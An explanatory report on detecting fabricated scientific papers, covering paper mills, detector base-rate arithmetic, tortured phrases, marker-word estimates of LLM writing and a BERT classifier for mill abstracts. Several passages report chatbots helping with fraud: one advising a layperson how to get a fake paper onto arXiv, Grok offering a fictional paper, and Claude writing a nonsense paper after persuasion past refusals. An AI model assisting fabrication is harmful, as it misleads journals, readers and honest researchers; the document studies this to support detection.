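# Detecting Fabricated Scientific Papers in the Age of Language Models

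## Fabricated papers and what it takes to detect them

A fabricated scientific paper reports experiments that nobody ran or data that nobody collected. Some of these papers come from individual researchers who invent results to advance their careers, and others from paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts in bulk and sell places on the author list. Journals rely on editors to choose what to publish and on peer reviewers, who are outside experts, to read manuscripts and advise the editors. Editors and reviewers generally trust that the authors did the work they describe.

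Mills have exploited that trust since at least the 2010s. For most of that time, many of their papers had visible flaws, such as odd wording, passages copied from other papers, or the same image used for several different experiments. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to write new text on request, can now produce fluent prose for almost no money, and image generators can do the same for figures. Publishers have responded with detectors, programs that score how suspect a manuscript, or part of one, is. The reliability of a detector's warning depends on what the program measures and what share of papers are fabricated.

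### What a paper mill sells

*Paper Mills* (Bishop, 2026), an essay for the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes businesses that sell authorship of papers and guarantee publication in a journal. The price typically depends on the journal's prestige and the buyer's position in the author list. Researchers buy authorship because many countries judge them by counts of publications and citations, and in some a publication record helps with promotion or a visa.

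Evidence on prices was mostly anecdotal until *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements that seven paper mills had posted on Telegram or their own websites. The median asking price was 788 US dollars for first place in the author list and 420 for fifth. Asking prices for first place ranged from 57 to 5,631 dollars. A paper with five places for sale at the median prices would bring in about 3,000 dollars. The researchers used a convenience sample of mills with public, text-based advertisements, so these figures are at best a rough guide to the market.

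The advertisements also show how wary the mills are. One Russian mill noticed that researchers were watching its website and added 17,763 fake contracts with titles derived from published articles. Mills have also changed an article's text between advertisement and publication so that nobody can match the two.

Before language models, mills probably produced papers at this volume by using templates, ready-made sentences in which only the technical terms vary. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) lists other marks of the method, including incorrect reagents, photoshopped or reused figures, and sections that do not fit together. Genetics suited templates especially well because thousands of human genes are little studied. A mill could take a genuine study, substitute another gene's name and keep much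 of the rest, often including the figures and tables.

Bishop recounts how Jennifer Byrne, then a cancer biologist, came across a flurry of similar articles about a rare gene. The articles gave a nucleotide sequence, the string of genetic letters that identifies a gene, that did not match the gene in the title. Getting a gene's sequence right takes knowledge that changing its name does not. Byrne and the computer scientist Cyril Labbé then ran an automated search of 12,000 papers on human genes and found wrong sequences in 700. These may not all come from paper mills, since honest laboratories make the same mistake.

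Besides making convincing fakes, paper mills pay editors to accept papers or get their own people appointed as editors. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation in which a mill offered one editor 3,000 dollars for every paper accepted. Screening submissions with a detector does little good if the editor who reads the results works for the mill.

### How many there are

Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate that paper mills have published more than 400,000 suspected papers in the past twenty years. Mill papers make up perhaps 3% of the literature in biology and medicine. The reported share of submissions that come from mills ranges from 2% to 46% across journals, probably in part because mills return to journals that have accepted their work before.

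The largest known case is Hindawi, a scientific journal publisher that the American company Wiley bought in 2021. Wiley later retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles and shut 19 journals over two years. The Week (2024) puts the total slightly higher, at more than 11,300 retractions. More than 8,000 of the retractions came in 2023, and Wiley estimated that it lost 35 to 40 million dollars in revenue that year (Lumb, 2024, *Correcting the record*).

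Retractions are a poor measure of the problem, though. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student in Tallinn whose work is the subject of Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), calls them a measure of "cleanup". The public database of Retraction Watch, a group that records withdrawn papers, lists about 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025, for all reasons. Even if all of them were mill papers, they would be only about 15% of the suspected 400,000. Sokolov also compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records, centred on computer science, and found that fewer than 2% cited direct misconduct over authorship. Authorship is sold in private conversations, and publishers usually record only what they can prove. So nobody has a complete list of fabricated papers to test a detector against, and existing lists over-represent the fakes that were easiest to catch.

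### What a language model changes

Paul Ginsparg is the physicist who founded arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers before peer review. Singh (2025), an ethnographer of scientific work, reports that while Ginsparg was hiking with his son, the son asked a chatbot on his phone how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, and with no technical content from the user, the chatbot produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv. When the son asked whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, it advised registering with an institutional email address.

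Readers have long used good prose as a rough sign of good work, and Ginsparg worries that it no longer is one. Moderators at arXiv could once reject a hopeless paper at a glance. Now the abstract and even single paragraphs look reasonable, and the gaps appear only when someone follows the whole argument. ArXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, and its rejection rate has climbed sharply since 2023. Ginsparg attributes the surge mainly to new submitters, some of them sincere people whom a chatbot has over-encouraged.

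For *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper*, Turner (2026) had Claude write a deliberately nonsensical paper. It claimed to recover how proteins fold from measurements of gene activity, which contain no such information. It had four invented authors, professional-looking charts, comparisons with eight real methods, a theorem and 35 genuine references, none of which were related to the claims they were cited for. Turner thought a reader would need expertise in both machine learning and genomics to notice that the paper was nonsense.

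Chatbots have made fabricated manuscripts cheap to produce, but paper mills also charge for a place in a journal. Chatbots don't supply a friendly editor, so they may save mills only a modest amount. The change is bigger for individual cheats, who used to need either the money to hire a mill or enough knowledge of a field to imitate it. They now need neither to produce a manuscript that looks right.

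Language models could limit fabrication by refusing to help with it. In March 2026 *Nature* reported a test of 13 models, with requests ranging from genuine curiosity to blatant academic fraud. According to Semafor's summary, *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* (2026), the models were willing to help with fraud, though some resisted more than others. xAI's Grok offered a "completely fictional" paper, while Anthropic's Claude usually declined.

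Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar test that the company ran. A second model played the user over several turns of conversation, with five levels of intent ranging from innocent to openly fraudulent. At the most innocent level, the user had watched videos about quantum physics and wanted to write up an idea. At the most fraudulent, the user asked outright for a fake affiliation, plausible fake data and a way past plagiarism checks, in order to get a fraudulent paper onto arXiv. The simulated user had instructions to contribute no ideas and do none of the work. A third model graded each reply on a scale from explicit refusal to full assistance. Claude Opus 4.6 began generating fake content in response to one of 90 prompts.

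That rate is low, but it comes from the model's maker, which used an earlier Claude model as the judge. (Anthropic tested that judge separately for favouritism towards Claude and found very little.) The rate was also measured with scripted users. The same model wrote Turner's nonsense paper after a few refusals and some persuasion that the purpose was educational. That was true in Turner's case, but a cheat could make the same claim. Someone who wants a fake paper also needs only one of the 13 models to agree.

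### Scoring a detector

If refusals will not stop fabricated manuscripts from arriving, journals have to find them in the pile. Four numbers describe how well a detector does this. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad papers that it catches. Its *false positive rate* is the share of good papers that it wrongly flags. The *base rate* is the share of all the papers screened that are really bad. An editor with a flagged paper on the desk mostly wants to know the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged papers that are really bad, and this follows from the other three:

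positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all papers that are bad and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are good but flagged.

The table shows the results of running 10,000 manuscripts through an imaginary detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, at three base rates. The upper two are the ends of the range that Scancar and colleagues report for mill submissions. The lowest comes from the STM Integrity Hub, a screening service that publishers share. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*, the hub checks about 125,000 papers a month and finds an estimated 1,000 suspect ones, or 0.8%. This is a detection rate, so the true base rate could be higher or lower.

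| Base rate | Bad papers | Bad papers caught | Good papers flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80 | 72 | 496 | 13% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 46% | 4,600 | 4,140 | 270 | 94% |

The detector is the same in every row, but its flags are nearly always right at a journal that mills have overrun and mostly wrong at an ordinary one. For even half its flags to be correct at a base rate of 2%, its false positive rate would have to fall below about 1.8%. At the hub's volume, a false positive rate of just 1% would put over 1,200 honest papers under suspicion every month, more than the number of suspect papers the hub finds. This is a good reason for the practice Chemistry World describes, in which publishers' tools flag a manuscript but do not make the final decision.

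### AI-written and fabricated are different things

All of this assumes that the detector is meant to find bad papers. Many of the best-known products instead detect text that a language model wrote. The two are easy to confuse because someone who fabricates a paper with a chatbot produces both, but an honest researcher may use the same chatbot. *AI for scientific integrity* (Pellegrina and Helmy, 2025) lists drafting, editing, summarising earlier work and writing code among the ordinary uses, and Ginsparg considers it benign for non-native speakers to tidy their English this way.

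Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, of which 200 (2%) are fabricated, and a language model wrote all 200. Suppose a model also helped write 1,960 (20%) of the 9,800 honest papers. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag 2,160 papers, of which only 200, or about 9%, are fabricated.

Better engineering cannot fix this, since the detector is already perfect at detecting model use. When it is used to detect fabrication, its sensitivity is 100% and its false positive rate is 20%, which is the share of honest authors who use a model. That share is rising, and *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts it above half in one field. If half of honest authors used a model, about 4% of the detector's flags would be correct. If every author used one, it would flag every paper, and the flags would not help an editor find the fabricated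 ones.

Papers can also be fabricated without AI. The gene papers that Byrne spotted were fabricated from templates, and a perfect detector of AI writing would miss any that people had assembled by hand. In *A new type of paper mill*, Dolores-Cuenca (2026) warns that mills could use AI systems to find important mathematical questions, solve a small percentage of them and write up the results for sale. Such a paper would be AI-written and its buyer would be committing fraud, but its theorem could be correct.

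Detecting fabrication itself requires examining what a paper claims. Turner gave the nonsense paper to a fresh session of the model that had written it, without access to the original conversation, and asked for a conference review. The review recommended a strong reject. It objected that gene activity is not evidence about folding, that the results had no error bars, that the studies cited as confirmation did not confirm anything, and that the link to the code did not work. None of its main objections depended on whether a machine had written the text. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one deliberately absurd paper, and paper mills typically produce dull, plausible ones. Turner also gave the reviewer no honest papers, so the experiment provides no false positive rate.

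People who work on the problem tend to favour one of three answers. Some think detectors can keep up with generators, as long as developers keep retraining the detectors as the fakes change. Others would stop relying on wording and look mainly at things that are harder to fake, such as raw data and records of who did the work. Some doubt that any screening will be enough while employers reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, because paper mills, as Bishop points out, exist to meet a demand.

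## Telltale wording: tortured phrases and overused words

Checking a paper's claims takes an expert, but a computer can search millions of papers for a list of words. Researchers flag individual papers by searching for phrases that no specialist would write. They also count ordinary words that language models overuse, to estimate how much of a literature was written or edited with the models.

### Where tortured phrases come from

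Journals check submissions for plagiarism with software that looks for runs of words matching earlier papers. A cheat who has copied a passage can get past the check with a paraphrasing tool, which replaces words with synonyms until the match disappears. The tool works word by word, so it also replaces words that have a technical meaning only as a group. "Breast cancer" turns into "bosom peril", and "signal to noise" into "sign to clamor".

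Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named these expressions in *Tortured phrases*. They noticed the first few by chance, searched for other papers that contained them, and collected more phrases from those papers. For each phrase they had to work out the expected term, such as "workflow engine" for "work process motor". In May 2021 they searched a full-text database with a list of 30 phrases. At that stage they suspected that advanced language models had produced the phrases, a hypothesis they set out in *Flagging suspect publications and crowdsourcing post-publication reassessments*.

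*From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) argues that tortured phrases do not come from honest authors with limited English, because non-native speakers may write awkward sentences but tend to know the technical terms of their own field. An oncologist, for example, has read the words "breast cancer" thousands of times. A tortured phrase is therefore strong evidence that somebody disguised copied text. It does not quite prove fabrication, since an author might disguise a copied introduction and still have done the experiments.

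### Searching 130 million articles

The three researchers built their search into the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website. Its list has grown to more than 7,000 expressions, which the screener searches for in Dimensions, a database of about 130 million scientific articles.

The matching is looser than a search for exact phrases. According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an entry can match several words anywhere within a five-word window, which catches variants with other words in between. Other entries need further evidence. For example, the screener counts "profound learning" only when "deep learning" also appears in the article, presumably because an essay on education might use "profound learning" in its ordinary sense.

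According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page, an article goes on the public list if it contains at least five tortured phrases or a single obvious one. People then read the flagged articles and post what they find on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. This step is necessary because the screener can also flag articles that quote tortured phrases to discuss them. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* is such an article, and its author expected the screener to flag it and a human reader to clear it.

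By early 2025 the screener had found tortured phrases in 18,582 documents, most of them in science and engineering, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). Even if all of these documents came from paper mills, they would make up less than 5% of the 400,000 suspected mill papers.

The list of known tortured phrases grows only as fast as people find new ones. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) tried to automate the search by using a language model's word predictions to pick out noun phrases containing unlikely words. The best version found 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of the phrases it picked out were actually tortured, so a specialist still had to check them.

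*Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, converts the list of tortured phrases into regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches directly against a text, so that publishers can check their own manuscripts without subscribing to Dimensions. In a test on Hindawi articles from 2020 to 2022, the new program flagged 2,455 articles. The original screener had also flagged 1,948 of these, which is 58% of the 3,371 articles in the comparison.

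The researchers went through the top 200 results to find out why the two programs disagreed. In 100 results, both programs had found a listed expression. Another 48 were false positives, which the researchers traced to faults in the screener's queries and to the way the database handles special characters and figures. The remaining 52 were false negatives, caused by badly designed list entries or by the new program leaving out figures, tables and references. These results are useful for repairing the software, but a "true positive" here only means that both programs found the same words. Nobody checked whether the articles were fabricated, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate the sensitivity or false positive rate for detecting fabrication.

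### SCIgen and leftover chatbot sentences

Some of the screener's other detectors look for older kinds of machine-written text. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen in 2005 to produce nonsense computer science papers, and Mathgen does the same for mathematics. Both programs fill the gaps in ready-made sentences with random technical terms. The ready-made wording recurs across papers, so searching for it finds them.

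Chatbots don't use fixed sentences in this way, but careless users sometimes paste remarks that the chatbot addressed to them into their papers. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "as an AI language model" and read every result to exclude innocent uses. The resulting collection, Academ-AI, had 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers at the time of the analysis, and Glynn has added more since.

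About 55% of the 500 excerpts used "I" or "my" where the speaker was plainly the chatbot. Almost half mentioned the model's knowledge cutoff date, and 32% contained a variant of "Certainly, here is". One article on lithium batteries, which the journal eventually retracted, opened its introduction with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Another article, on a treatment for COVID-19, still mentions the chatbot's "last knowledge update" even though the journal has published a correction.

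Well-known publishers produced only 13% of the journal articles in the collection but 88% of the conference papers, most of which came from the engineering society IEEE. Around 7% of the documents had publication dates before 2022, when ChatGPT had not yet been released. Glynn had already excluded early papers whose dates a reputable index confirmed, and notes that unscrupulous publishers can falsify dates.

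A leftover sentence is close to proof that a chatbot wrote part of the text, and it suggests that no author, reviewer or editor read that part carefully. The study itself may still be real. Such sentences are rare among the millions of papers published each year, and an author can catch them by reading the manuscript once before submitting it.

### Are tortured phrases disappearing?

Ophélie Fraisier-Vannier, a researcher who joined Cabanac's team to work on fraud detection, called the tortured phrases detector "kind of outdated" in an interview with Civinini in *Zombie Hunters*. Paper mills used to copy an article and then swap in synonyms to hide the copying. A language model can write a new article, so there is no copying to hide. Even when a model is asked to paraphrase an old article, it keeps "breast cancer" unchanged because the two words appear together so often in its training data.

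This reasoning is convincing, but there is little published data on whether the phrases have declined. Clausse and colleagues chose 2020 to 2022 for their benchmark because the screener had flagged the most articles in those years, about 3,400. A peak then would fit the explanation, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the benchmark covers only Hindawi, and Wiley soon began retracting thousands of Hindawi papers and closing journals, so the number would probably have fallen anyway. Recent papers may also look cleaner than they are because nobody has yet noticed their odd phrases and added them to the list.

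### Counting excess words

Fluent language models overuse certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, consider it plausible that this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. If raters treat certain words as a sign of quality, the model learns to use them more.

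Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used these habits to measure how many scientists write with language models. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths in the pandemic, which compare the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They analyzed 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

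For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in each year, then drew a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 shares and extended it to 2024. They left out 2023 because language models might already have affected it. If a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.2% in 2022, the line reaches 4.6% in 2024. If the word actually appeared in 6% of abstracts in 2024, the excess is 1.4 percentage points.

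Word use also changes for other reasons, so the researchers checked what kinds of words had risen. In 2021, 190 words passed their threshold for unusual growth, nearly all of them tied to the pandemic, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 454 words passed it. Almost all of these were style words, and two thirds of the style words were verbs. Biologists used "showcasing" ten times as often as expected, an increase that no new disease or research topic would explain.

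The excess for a single word gives a minimum estimate of AI use. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so if language models caused the whole excess, they processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Many processed abstracts won't contain that word, so the researchers repeated the calculation for abstracts that contained any word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year.

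### From a minimum to an estimate

A minimum can be far below the true figure. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, raised it with some algebra. Let *P* be the share of documents that contain a marker word and *Q* the share that would contain one if nobody used a language model. Let *β* be the share of documents that are AI-assisted, and *m* the share of those that contain a marker word. Then

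*P* = (1 − *β*) × *Q* + *β* × *m*, and so *β* = (*P* − *Q*) ÷ (*m* − *Q*).

Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible value of *β*, which is (*P* − *Q*) ÷ (1 − *Q*). In December 2025, for example, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. The excess is 17 percentage points, so the lowest possible value of *β* is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%.

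The researchers then chose groups of marker words so common that almost every assisted text should contain at least one. Because this brings *m* close to 1, they treat the result as an estimate instead of a minimum. The estimate was 31% of abstracts in 2024, more than double the earlier figure, and 53% in 2025. For full papers, it reached 89% in December 2025.

The estimate for full papers is the least reliable. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* repeated the calculation on the full text of astronomy papers, using neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" that models are not expected to favour. The result should have been about zero, but it was 51%, higher than the 47% for real marker words. This happened because the typical paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain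 any given word at least once.

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but they gave the simulation the correct value of *Q*. The test therefore confirms their algebra but doesn't test whether a straight line predicts how people would have written in 2025. Their results for passages of equal length avoid the problem of papers getting longer. In 255-word samples from December 2025, they found signs of AI assistance in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% from methods sections.

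For its own estimate, the astronomy study counted marker words in proportion to a paper's length. It measured how common these words are in assisted prose by using 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using a language model. It estimated that 54% of papers in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026 were written with a language model's help. The 2025 estimate varied widely under different assumptions but never fell below 36%.

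Other groups have used different methods. Liang and colleagues collected human-written text, generated more with a model, and found the mixture whose word frequencies best matched those in published papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) counted papers containing at least two of eight marker words and compared the total with the fastest growth seen before 2023. More recent counts by field include *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) and, for computer science preprints, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026).

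| Literature | Period | Estimated AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints | to January 2024 | up to 17.5% | Liang and colleagues, in Gray |
| Computer science preprints | to September 2024 | up to 22% | Liang and colleagues, in Gray |
| Nature Portfolio journals | to September 2024 | up to 9% | Liang and colleagues, in Gray |
| All fields, full text | 2024 | 12% | Gray |
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | at least 13.5% | Kobak and colleagues |
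| Biomedical abstracts | 2025 | 53% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Civil and environmental engineering abstracts | 2025 | 18.8% | *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* |
| Computer science preprints, without reviews | 2025 | 18.9% | *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* |
| Astronomy, full text | 2025 | 54% | *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* |

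Much of the spread in the table comes from the methods, so it doesn't reliably rank the fields. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two groups estimated AI use in the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 18% and 35%, because they had used different models and prompts to produce their samples of machine text. The rise over time is more trustworthy because it appears whichever method researchers use.

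### Why a marker word can't convict a paper

In December 2025, 50 of every 100 biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", and about 33 would have contained it anyway. The other 17 or so are evidence that people are using language models, but the count doesn't show which abstracts they are.

Rarer words are better evidence of chatbot use. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, so only about one in 28 of the abstracts containing it would have done so without language models. An editor who saw the word that year could reasonably suspect a chatbot. But few abstracts contain it, and the suspicion weakens as people start using the word themselves. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found "delve", "meticulous" and other words ChatGPT favours spreading in spontaneous speech.

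Suspicion based on these words would also fall unevenly across countries. Kobak and colleagues found an excess of about 5% in abstracts from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% in those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers who work in a second language may use models more, for translation and editing. Kobak and colleagues also suggest that native speakers may use models just as much but be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words.

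Knowing that a model helped write a paper would not settle whether the paper was fabricated. Nearly all the astronomers who disclosed using a model said they used it for grammar, clarity or other language editing. However, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) found in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* that marker words appeared more often in papers that journals later retracted, and Gray estimates that papers with marker words are retracted at perhaps almost twice the rate of other papers.

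If fabrication is rare, a paper with marker words is still unlikely to be fabricated, even at twice the risk of other papers. Suppose that 2% of papers are fabricated, that 12% contain marker words, and that the marked papers are twice as likely to be fabricated as the others. Then about 3.6% of the marked papers are fabricated, and an editor who rejected them all would be wrong about 96% of the time.

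### How "delve" faded

In March and April 2024, several research groups published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses, which attracted wide attention. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked the words month by month in arXiv abstracts. "Delve", "intricate", "realm" and other publicised words began to decline in April 2024, after more than a year of growth, while "significant" and "additionally" kept rising.

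Another group had suggested that the decline came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that it started too early for GPT-4o to be the cause. The words that became less common came from two widely cited papers, while "significant" and "additionally" came from an earlier paper by Geng and Trotta that had far fewer citations. This difference fits the idea that authors read the lists and removed the words, though "significant" is also so ordinary that authors would be unlikely to remove it.

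Later studies found that marker words faded elsewhere too. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined 44 years of papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction and found that marker words spiked around 2024 and then declined. In the astronomy papers, AI-assisted prose contained 3.5 times the normal rate of marker words in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026, while the estimated number of assisted papers kept growing. Anyone who assumed a constant rate would have wrongly concluded that AI use was falling.

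Lists of marker words go out of date, as engineering abstracts show. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, tracked 31 marker words in the abstracts of more than 200 journals. Their combined frequency peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and fell to 51.5 by December. From the first half of 2025 to the second, "showcase" fell by 34% and "additionally" by 28%, while "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%. "Additionally" had still been rising in Geng and Trotta's data. Cokyasar can't tell whether authors had changed their habits or newer models used different words, and both seem likely.

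### The cost of publishing a list

The screener's list of tortured phrases is public, so a paper mill can search its own manuscripts for them before submitting. The screener's website also names many of the publishers that use the tool, including Wiley, Springer Nature and Elsevier. Marker words are even easier to avoid. When Geng and Trotta told a version of GPT-4o not to use four of them, the words became much rarer in its output but didn't disappear.

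Gray suggests looking instead for words that models use too little. A cheat can easily delete "pivotal", but adding missing words so that they sound natural takes more work. Geng and Trotta found, for example, that "is" and "are" slowly became less common in arXiv abstracts. Such subtle habits may persist for longer after they are publicized. But they are visible only across thousands of texts, so they can help measure model use across a literature but can't help an editor judge a single manuscript.

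Keeping the lists secret would not obviously be better. The screener depends on readers to report new phrases and on volunteers to check its results, and publishers need the list to screen submissions. Publishing the lists also doesn't make old papers harder to detect. Although a mill can change its next manuscript, it can't remove "bosom peril" from the copies of a 2019 article that libraries and databases already hold, and every phrase added to the list allows a new search of the whole archive.

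Tortured phrases are therefore most useful for checking papers from before ChatGPT, many of which haven't been checked yet. In new submissions, they will mainly catch people who still use old software. Fraisier-Vannier expects her team to rely less on keywords and more on references, looking for ones that don't exist or have nothing to do with the paper's subject.

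## A classifier trained on retracted paper mill articles

A list of tortured phrases catches only wording that somebody has already noticed. In January 2026, Scancar, Jennifer Byrne and colleagues described in the BMJ a program that learns patterns from examples. They trained it to distinguish cancer papers retracted as paper-mill products from papers they had reason to trust. When they ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers, it flagged almost one in ten.

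### The training examples

The examples of paper mill articles came from the Retraction Watch database, which tags some retractions "paper mill". The researchers found 2,270 tagged cancer papers in PubMed and dropped 68 because journals had replaced the original text with a retraction notice, leaving 2,202. They used only titles and abstracts because many full papers are behind paywalls.

Genuine papers to serve as controls were harder to choose because nobody can certify that an ordinary paper is honest. The researchers picked 2,202 papers from places where they expected few paper mill articles. About a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no mill retractions in the database. Another third came from four prestigious journals, including *Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*. To stop the program from simply learning how Chinese authors write English, they added 600 highly cited papers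 from Taiwan and 101 papers that authors at Chinese institutions had published in the same four journals. They removed any control that had a complaint on PubPeer.

### How the program scores an abstract

The program is a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, and people use it to classify text rather than generate it. Google trained it to predict missing words from the words on both sides, and through this it learned the general patterns of English sentences. Scancar and colleagues added a final layer that outputs a probability, then trained the model further on their labelled examples.

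BERT can take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and some abstracts are longer, so the researchers split each title and abstract into sentences and gave every sentence its paper's label. A bland sentence such as "lung cancer is a leading cause of death" will appear under both labels, so training should push its score towards the middle, while a stock sentence that recurs mainly in mill papers should get a high score.

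The program scores each sentence of a new paper and averages the scores. If five sentences score 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35, the paper scores 0.7. The program flags the paper if its score passes a threshold, which the researchers chose to keep false positives rare. They also tried using the order of the sentences, but this worked no better than the plain average.

### Why it isn't a detector of AI writing

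The researchers hypothesized that mills use templates for titles and abstracts as well as for the body of a paper. The most common subjects in the mill papers' titles were lung cancer and two kinds of RNA molecule, microRNAs and long non-coding RNAs. Both kinds include many named molecules, so a mill can swap one name for another in a template.

Most of the training examples also predate chatbots. The retracted papers date from 2007 to 2024, with a peak in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. The number of flagged papers fell slightly in 2023 and 2024, when language models spread through biomedical abstracts. It should have risen sharply if the program were detecting AI writing.

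The evidence for templates is still indirect, because nobody can tell from BERT which features it uses. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that a flagged paper might be a mill product, the result of other misconduct, honest work that a mill copied, or honest work that drew on mill papers, or it might have been flagged by mistake.

### Testing it

The researchers held back 551 of their labelled papers for a first test. The program correctly flagged 239 of the 276 mill papers, a sensitivity of 87%, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 275 controls, a specificity of 96%.

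A second test used 3,094 suspected mill papers and 3,100 new controls. The suspected papers came from lists that volunteer investigators had compiled online after finding manipulated images. The program caught 2,698 of them, again 87%, and wrongly flagged 27 controls, for a specificity of 99%.

The sensitivity held up on a list that other people had compiled from other evidence, which is reassuring. But both collections may well include papers from the same mills, so the second test doesn't show that the program would recognise a new mill's templates. The improvement in specificity may also be partly due to the controls, which in the second test came from the Nordic countries and the four prestigious journals, without the separate group of Taiwanese papers.

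The researchers also ran the program on 873 cancer papers from three earlier studies, which had reported wrong or unverifiable genetic sequences or cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories grow and share for experiments). The program had no information about the errors, but it flagged 630 of the papers (72%). Honest laboratories make such mistakes too, so nobody should expect 100%. This is probably the best evidence that the program detects more than the quirks of retraction lists, because checking a sequence or cell line doesn't depend on how the abstract is worded. But the program most readily flags papers on genes in cancer cells, so some of the 72% may reflect the papers' subject.

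### What a flag is worth

Suppose an editor screens 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 come from mills. At a sensitivity of 87%, the program flags 87 of them. At a specificity of 96%, it also flags 36 of the 900 genuine manuscripts. Of the 123 flagged manuscripts, 87 come from mills, so the positive predictive value is about 0.7, the figure Scancar and colleagues give for a base rate of 10%.

If only 20 of the 1,000 papers come from mills, the program catches about 17 and wrongly flags about 39, so the positive predictive value falls to about 0.3. The table adds the 3% estimate for biology and medicine and shows how much the predictive value depends on which test's specificity is right.

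| Share of papers from mills | Correct flags at 96% specificity | Correct flags at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 64% |
| 3% | 40% | 73% |
| 10% | 71% | 91% |

At a base rate of 2%, a difference of three percentage points in specificity determines whether most flagged authors are guilty or innocent.

### One cancer paper in ten

Scancar and colleagues then screened 2,647,471 original cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The program flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% by the early 2020s.

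The program flagged 20% to 22% of papers on stomach, bone and liver cancer, the highest rates, but fewer than 2% of papers in epidemiology. It flagged 67% of the cancer papers from one publisher, Verduci Editore, all in a single journal. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley had rates closer to 10%, but they publish so much that they account for over 108,000 flagged papers between them. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, the program flagged more than 10% of the cancer papers published in 2022.

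The 9.87% is not an estimate of how many papers came from mills. It includes honest papers that the program flagged by mistake and leaves out mill papers that it missed. Both errors can be corrected for if their rates are known. Let *F* be the flagged share, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the true share of mill papers. Then

*F* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), and so *p* = (*F* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

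The first test gives *s* = 0.866 and *f* = 0.044, which makes *p* about 6.7%, or 177,000 papers. The second gives *s* = 0.872 and *f* = 0.009, which makes *p* about 10.4%, or 276,000 papers.

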